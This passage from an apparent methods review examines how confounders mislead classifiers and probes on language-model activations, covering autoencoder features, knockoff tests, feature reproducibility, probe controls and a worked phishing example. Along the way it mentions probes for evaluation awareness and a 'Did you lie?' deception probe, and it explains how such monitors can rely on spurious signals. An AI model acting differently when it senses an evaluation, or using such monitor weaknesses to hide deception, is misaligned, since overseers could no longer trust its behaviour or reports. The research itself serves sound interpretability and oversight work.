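All these experiments depend on somebody first thinking of a possible confounder, such as benchmark layout, persona belief or obedience, and then building cases that set it against the target. A fully crossed design also becomes impractical as the list grows, because each extra two-valued confounder doubles the number of cells. Crossing truth with layout, style, likelihood, persona belief and compliance would need 64 kinds of example. Von Klinski and colleagues tested possible confounders separately, which requires fewer kinds of example but can miss confounders that matter only in combination. Building the test cases can also introduce new possible confounders, as when a language model's rewrites came with answers that real benchmark questions don't have.

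Automatic searches, such as those using dictionary features, could in principle add to the list of suspected confounders. Nayan and colleagues tried this on a small scale with a probe for evaluation awareness on the 1-billion-parameter version of Gemma 3. No single feature pointed in nearly the same direction as the probe (the highest cosine similarity was below 0.20). Most of the features whose activity differed most between evaluation and deployment prompts described formatting, which researchers already suspected was a confounder. Nobody has yet reported such a search on the "Did you lie?" probe for Gemma 4, where the evidence for an unidentified confounder is strongest.

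## How a discovered confounder can be a false finding

A search through thousands of dictionary features will return candidates even when the classifier relies on no confounder. Suppose an autoencoder has 16,384 features, none of them related to the label, and an analyst tests each one at the 5% level. On average, 16,384 × 0.05, or about 819, will pass by chance. Because many features overlap, the number in any one search could be well above or below 819, but the average stays the same.

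Some of these false hits look convincing in a small data set. With 100 positive and 100 negative texts, the highest AUROC among 16,384 unrelated features would typically be about 0.66. With 1,000 texts of each kind, it would be about 0.55. These figures are for features that vary from text to text, and a feature that is zero on most texts stays closer to 0.5.

Retesting on new texts removes most chance findings. About 41 of the 819 would pass a second time, and half of those would point in the opposite direction from before. A Bonferroni correction is stricter, requiring a p-value below about 0.000003, but many weak but real associations would also fail that test.

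### Testing features against synthetic copies

Enkhbayar (2025), in *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?*, used *model-X knockoffs*, a way of controlling the false discovery rate that allows for overlap between features. It compares each feature with a synthetic copy, called a knockoff, which has no link of its own to the label. Swapping any set of features with their copies must leave the joint distribution of features and copies unchanged. The copies must also be independent of the label given the original features. The method has four steps:

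1. Generate a copy of each feature without using the labels.
2. Fit a sparse logistic regression that predicts the label from the features and the copies together.
3. Give each feature the score W = |β| − |β̃|, where β is the feature's weight and β̃ is its copy's.
4. Keep the features that score at least τ.

A feature that adds nothing to the prediction is as likely to score below zero as above it. The number of features scoring −t or lower is therefore an estimate of how many scored t or higher by chance. For a target rate q, the threshold is

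τ = min { t : (1 + #{W ≤ −t}) / #{W ≥ t} ≤ q }

Suppose q is 10%. If 60 features score at least 0.1 and nine score −0.1 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 9)/60, or about 17%, which is too high. If 40 score at least 0.2 and three score −0.2 or lower, the ratio is (1 + 3)/40, or 10%, so the analyst keeps the 40.

Enkhbayar applied this to 4,096 sentences from film reviews and an autoencoder with 32,768 features, trained on Pythia-70M. Estimating the correlations between features requires more texts than features, so Enkhbayar tested only the 512 features with the highest average activation. At a target of 10%, 129 of them passed.

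The 10% guarantee depends on how well the copies imitate the features. Enkhbayar drew them from a Gaussian model that matches the features' averages and correlations. Dictionary features are far from Gaussian, because they are never negative and most are zero on most texts. One of the three highest-scoring features was active on only 5% of the sentences, but a Gaussian copy of it would take a different value on every sentence. The true rate of false discoveries may therefore differ from 10%.

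Enkhbayar also concludes that the other 75% of the features are noise or spurious, which doesn't follow. A feature can fail the test because its effect is weak or because another feature carries the same information. The test is also limited to very active features, so it could miss a confounder such as a trace of one data source, which might appear in only a few texts.

Knockoffs also can't distinguish a confounder from the target concept. In the collection of human and ChatGPT texts, the final full stop is associated with the label, so a full-stop feature should pass. Knockoffs protect against chance associations, but an analyst still has to find out what the surviving features represent and whether the classifier uses them.

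### Two properties in one feature

A feature can have a real association with the label and still represent a mixture of target and confounder. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) showed in *Sparse but Wrong* how this happens in artificial data where they knew the true concepts. Each of the five concepts was present in 40% of the inputs, so an input contained two on average. One concept, A, tended to occur with each of the other four.

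An autoencoder with an average of two active features per input learned all five concepts correctly. The researchers then started another autoencoder from this solution but allowed it only 1.8 active features on average. Training moved it away from the correct solution, and the features for four of the concepts each absorbed some of the fifth, A, which tended to occur with them. In a version where A tended to be absent when the others were present, their features absorbed a negative amount of it.

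Mixing reduces the average error of an autoencoder that can activate too few features. If it can't activate a separate feature for A, it can include a little of A in the features that usually accompany A. In a larger experiment, inputs contained 11 of 50 concepts on average, but the autoencoder could activate only five features. Its mixed features gave a squared error of 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary of the true concepts under the same limit. Low reconstruction error is therefore poor evidence that the features are correct.

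Mixing is a particular danger for confounders because, by definition, they accompany the target. Training the autoencoder on a broad collection of texts reduces the risk. But Movva and colleagues trained their autoencoders on the texts they were studying, and Dugan and colleagues adapted theirs to the texts in their study. Both choices make mixing more likely.

An ablation is hard to interpret when the ablated feature mixes the confounder with the target. Suppose the target has the direction (1, 0), the confounder has (0, 1), and a feature described as the confounder points along (0.6, 0.8). Removing that direction reduces the confounder's component from 1 to 0.36, but it also reduces the target's from 1 to 0.64. If the classifier's accuracy then changes, either reduction could be the cause.

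Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose a way to check the number of active features without knowing the true concepts. They average the absolute cosine similarity between all pairs of feature directions, because features that have absorbed the same concept point in more similar directions. In the artificial data, this average was lowest at the correct number of active features. On Gemma 2, the number chosen this way also gave the best results for predicting a label from a few features. They conclude that most commonly used autoencoders have too few active features.

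The right number does not solve everything. In *SynthSAEBench*, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026) tested five types of autoencoder on artificial data with 16,384 known concepts, many of them correlated or arranged in hierarchies. None tracked the concepts perfectly, and the Matryoshka type, which tracked them best, reconstructed its input poorly. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) are optimistic that autoencoders can recover the basic features of a representation, but note that no method could separate two features that always occur together.

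### Features that do not recur

Another way to check a feature is to train a second autoencoder and look for a matching feature in it. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg found that about 70% of the features in dictionaries of about 4,000 features had matches in all five larger dictionaries they trained, the largest of which had 131,000. These autoencoders used embeddings of whole texts, but results on the internal activations of language models have been less encouraging.

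Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on different amounts of data and compared them with ones trained on 500 million tokens. They counted a feature as recovered if it had a one-to-one match with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 for both the encoder and decoder directions. The table shows their results on Gemma 2. BatchTopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of features active on average, while ReLU autoencoders use a sparsity penalty.

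| Training tokens | Recovered, BatchTopK | Recovered, ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| 5 million | 2.2% | 28.4% |
| 25 million | 16.9% | 41.1% |
| 50 million | 28.9% | 47.3% |

After 25 million tokens, reconstruction was already close to the full autoencoder's, so a dictionary can look finished while most of its features are still changing. In one loosely matched pair of features, the one from the smaller run was described in terms of cancer and medical research, and its counterpart in terms of mathematical expressions and code.

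The features that matter most in ablation tests can be the least reproducible. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on ten language models, changing the random seed between runs. They ranked features by how much ablating each one harmed the model's next-word predictions. In GPT-2, about 47 of the top 50 features had no match in another run, compared with about 27 of 50 features chosen at random.

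The cause is a handful of extremely large internal values that language models produce at certain tokens. They make 70% to 99.9% of the variation in the middle layers lie along one direction, the first principal component. Suppose a text has a value of 10 along that direction, written as (10, 0). One feature with direction (1, 0) can represent it. Two features with directions (0.6, 0.8) and (0.6, −0.8), each with an activation of about 8.3, can also represent it because their second components cancel.

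Limiting only the number of active features does not favor the first solution, so different runs of the autoencoder find different combinations. Ablating one feature of the pair leaves about (5, −6.7), and the large second component, which was not in the original representation, disrupts the model. The feature then appears important because of how the autoencoder divided up the signal. Consistent with this, removing only the part of a top feature outside the main direction caused 88% to 100% of the damage in the four models where Delisle and Tan tested this.

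A penalty on the size of activations favours the single feature, which needs a total activation of 10 instead of 16.7. With a small penalty added, 94.9% of GPT-2's top 50 features recurred, up from 6.4%, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. For an existing autoencoder, Delisle and Tan suggest excluding every feature whose squared cosine similarity with the first principal component is 0.01 or more. This removed at most 4% of the features, and 77.5% to 96% of the new top 50 recurred.

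The reported reconstruction quality can hide the same problem. If the main direction holds a share w of the variance and the autoencoder reconstructs it almost perfectly, the unexplained share of the remaining variance is about 1/(1 − w) times the reported unexplained share. One autoencoder for Qwen 2.5 explained 99.96% of the total variance but left 33% of the variance outside the main direction unexplained, and a subtle property such as tone could easily be in that 33%.

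Earlier searches for confounders may not all have this problem. In Gemma 2, which several of them used, about 90% of the top features recurred. Delisle and Tan also measured damage to next-word prediction, whereas Marks and colleagues ranked features by their effect on a classifier. When Delisle and Tan chose features by how well the features predicted a label, classifiers built from the ordinary and corrected dictionaries were almost equally accurate.

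Even with a fixed set of features, the ranking can be unstable. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026) examined neurons that a sparse classifier selects to predict when a language model will invent an answer, in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*. Of 22 neurons selected in Gemma 3, 19 correlated above 0.7 with a neuron that was not selected. When the researchers resampled the training examples and repeated the selection, two selections shared on average 45% to 69% of the neurons that appeared in either. This fits the tendency of sparse classifiers to keep only one of several correlated features.

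A feature that does not recur may still have led the analyst to a real confounder. Reproducibility matters most when the feature is the only way to measure the supposed confounder.

### What a description score leaves out

Automatic descriptions can be wrong. For example, GPT-4o described the feature for Italian places as a list of scientific authors. A description can also fit every example an analyst sees and still be misleading, because those examples include only cases where the feature is active and leave out cases where it should have been active but wasn't.

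Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, measured a feature's *sensitivity*, the share of new passages that activate it when they are written to resemble passages that already do. To get the new passages, they gave a language model 15 passages that activated the feature, without any description, and asked for ten similar ones. They tested a dictionary of a million features for Gemma 2, leaving out rare features and those that needed a long context. Of the 1,347 features with a description score of at least 0.9, 82 activated on half or fewer of the new passages, including 23 that activated on a fifth or fewer.

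The new passages seem to have been fair tests. Blind raters judged that 79% of the generated passages that failed to activate a feature were indistinguishable from its real examples. They judged the same of 83% of the real examples.

Low sensitivity makes a confounder look weaker than it is. Suppose 80% of positive texts and 20% of negative ones are informal, a difference of 60 percentage points. A feature that is active on half of the informal texts and no others will show a difference of only 30 points. Sensitivity is lower in larger dictionaries. It averaged 0.92 to 0.94 with 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 with a million.

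A good description also doesn't show that the language model learned the property. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained autoencoders on Pythia models whose weights they had replaced with random numbers. These models had learned nothing, yet their features' descriptions scored about as well as those from the trained models in many settings, especially with the larger models. To check the scoring, they also gave a trained model random noise in place of each token's embedding, and the scores fell to about chance.

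The random models' features tended to respond to one or a few tokens. In the trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A random network's activations still carry information about its input tokens, so an autoencoder can find a clear feature for "sauna" or a full stop even if the network has learned nothing about either.

Such a feature could still reveal a real confounder. In a search for confounders, comparing the trained network with a random one shows how much the trained network contributed. If the random network yields an equally predictive feature, the confounder is probably visible in the tokens, and a word count might have found it. A supposed feature for sarcasm or obedience that predicts no better than its random counterpart is probably responding to particular words.

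### Encoded but unused

A property can be real, well described and easy to read from the representation without affecting the classifier's answers. A probe's accuracy is hard to interpret even as evidence that the representation encodes the property. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) introduced the comparison with random labels mentioned earlier. In a control task for parts of speech, each distinct word gets the same random tag wherever it occurs, so the probe has to memorise the tags. The probe's *selectivity* is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. Linear probes were more selective than small neural networks with similar accuracy on the real task.

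Selectivity, the gap between a probe's accuracy on real tags and on random ones, can mislead if the representation itself helps with the random task. A representation that identifies each word contains what a probe needs to look up that word's random tag. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) describes a probe that reached 74.48% accuracy on random tags, only 19.80 points below its accuracy on real ones. This made it the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite.

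Random labels also don't show whether the probe has learned a confounder instead of the target. A control that tests for this must preserve the link between the suspected confounder and the label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses such a control. Its probes predict whether copying an internal state from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will help the model answer correctly. States from early in the reasoning helped more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position. The control shuffled the labels only among states at the same position. Probes trained on the real labels still did better, by an average of 0.284 AUROC on Llama 3.1 and 0.263 on Qwen 2.5.

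The same control would work for the full stop. An analyst could shuffle the author labels among texts that end in a full stop, and separately among those that don't. A probe trained on the shuffled labels can still learn to use the full stop, so if a probe trained on the real labels does better, its advantage must come from something else.

Lysnæs-Larsen, Eggen and Strümke (2025), in *Probing the Probes*, went further and deliberately trained probes on false positives. They used an image network and 148 concepts, such as horses. For each concept, they trained an ordinary probe on 50 pictures with the concept and 50 without it. In the case of horses, they then collected 50 pictures without a horse that the probe had classified as "horse". They trained a second probe to separate these false positives from other pictures without horses, so its training data contained no horses.

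When the researchers tested both kinds of probe on real horses and the other concepts, the ordinary probes averaged 81% accuracy and the deliberately misaligned ones 74%, compared with 50% for guessing. The directions of the two kinds of probe had an average cosine similarity of 0.62, compared with 0.44 for the probes for sinks and toilets, which often appear in the same rooms. High accuracy is therefore weak evidence that a probe has learned the intended concept.

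The results don't show that most of an ordinary probe's accuracy comes from confounders. A false positive for "horse" might be a cow, and what a cow shares with a horse is partly relevant to recognising horses. Some similarity between the two probes is also guaranteed, because the first one's mistakes are the second one's training labels. Stronger evidence comes from removing the shared part of the direction:

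v′ = v − (u·v) u

Here v is the ordinary probe's direction and u is the misaligned one's, both of length 1. Pictures generated to activate the original probe for cars contained roads and vegetation, which were much less prominent after the subtraction.

These controls test only what a probe can read, so they can't establish that another classifier uses it. An intervention can, but it needs a control too. When Cavus and colleagues switched off their selected neurons, Gemma 3's accuracy on trivia questions fell from 49.6% to 47.2%. Switching off random neurons in the same layers gave 48.2%, so more than half of the fall could have come from switching off neurons in those layers, regardless of which ones. Their significance test compared switching off the selected neurons with no intervention, rather than with switching off random ones.

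### Confounders that inspection misses

The opposite error is to find nothing suspicious in a classifier and conclude that it has no confounder. An auditor might have made this error with the "Did you lie?" probe on Gemma 4. *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) tested how often explanations reveal a confounder to someone who doesn't already suspect it.

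Researchers planted confounders in X-rays of hands and knees and in photographs of dogs. Two were visible, a hospital tag and a pattern of stripes, and the third was a blurred background. During training, each confounder appeared with only one class. To confirm that a network relied on a confounder, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had not assigned to that class and counted how often the network's answer changed to the class. They considered a network to rely on the confounder if its answer changed more than 85% of the time. In the comparison networks, this happened less than 10% of the time for every class and confounder.

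Adebayo and colleagues tested three kinds of explanation: heatmaps of the important pixels, scores for how strongly named concepts affect the answer, and lists of the most influential training pictures. They first compared the explanations for the two sorts of network on ordinary pictures without the confounder, which may be all that an unsuspecting user looks at. None of the methods reliably distinguished the networks. Heatmaps could also give a false alarm by highlighting the tag in a network that did not rely on it.

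In a blinded study, 200 people saw a dog classifier's predictions, with or without explanations, and rated from 1 to 5 how likely they were to recommend using it. About half had trained a machine learning model before. In half of the conditions, participants were warned about possible confounders. Without the warning, none of the explanations helped people detect a confounder. With it, only the concept scores helped, and only for visible confounders.

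People found the source tags on horse photographs by looking at heatmaps. Those tags were visible and common, so anyone inspecting enough heatmaps would come across them. A blurred background is harder to notice, even in a heatmap that highlights it, and the same is probably true of tone and formality in a text.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) proposes a measure for comparing all types of explanation when the confounder is unknown, and reaches the more favourable conclusion that some may be effective. However, a score can reflect a difference between explanations that a person would overlook. The experiments that planted gender as a confounder and searched dictionary features for it had no blinded group like the one in the dog study.

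### From a candidate to a claim of reliance

In an invented example, a company has trained a classifier on a language model's activations to detect phishing emails. An analyst searches 16,384 dictionary features using 1,000 phishing emails and 1,000 legitimate ones. One feature, described as "formal greetings", has an AUROC of 0.71. The highest AUROC among all the features would be about 0.55 by chance, and this feature scores 0.71 again on new emails from the same source, so the association is real in this data.

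The description of the feature is less certain. The analyst reads emails with high, low and zero activation and notices that the feature is active on the blank line after the greeting. To test this, the analyst has a language model write 20 emails with a blank line after the greeting and 20 with the same greetings but no blank line. The feature is active on 18 of the first set and one of the second. The analyst then replaces the feature with a short program that checks for the blank line, and finds it in 80% of the phishing emails and 30% of the legitimate ones. Because the program has replaced the feature, it no longer matters whether the feature was mixed or would recur in another autoencoder.

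Blank lines might be a habit of people who write phishing emails, so the analyst checks how the company collected the data and finds that the program used to archive most of the legitimate emails deletes blank lines. The property reflects how the emails were stored rather than whether they are fraudulent, so it is a confounder for this purpose.

A dictionary feature detects the blank line, so the representation encodes it, but the classifier might still ignore it. The analyst deletes the line from 400 phishing emails and adds it to 400 legitimate emails that lack it. A program makes the changes, which avoids the side effects of having a language model rewrite the text. As a control, the analyst makes the same change just before the signature.

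| Edit | Phishing emails flagged | Legitimate emails flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3% |
| Blank line after the greeting | 71% | 22% |
| Blank line before the signature | 95% | 4% |

The correct labels are the same in every row, and the control edit has almost no effect. The classifier therefore relies partly on the blank line after the greeting, though it still catches most phishing emails without that line.

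For the final test, the company collects new emails of both kinds and stores them the same way. The classifier catches only 70% of the phishing emails without a blank line, its worst group. The analyst retrains it after deleting the blank line from every training email, and the figure rises to 90%. Retraining after deleting the line before the signature gives 71%. If the first retraining had not helped either, the analyst would next have suspected some other trace of the archive program, such as the way it breaks long lines.
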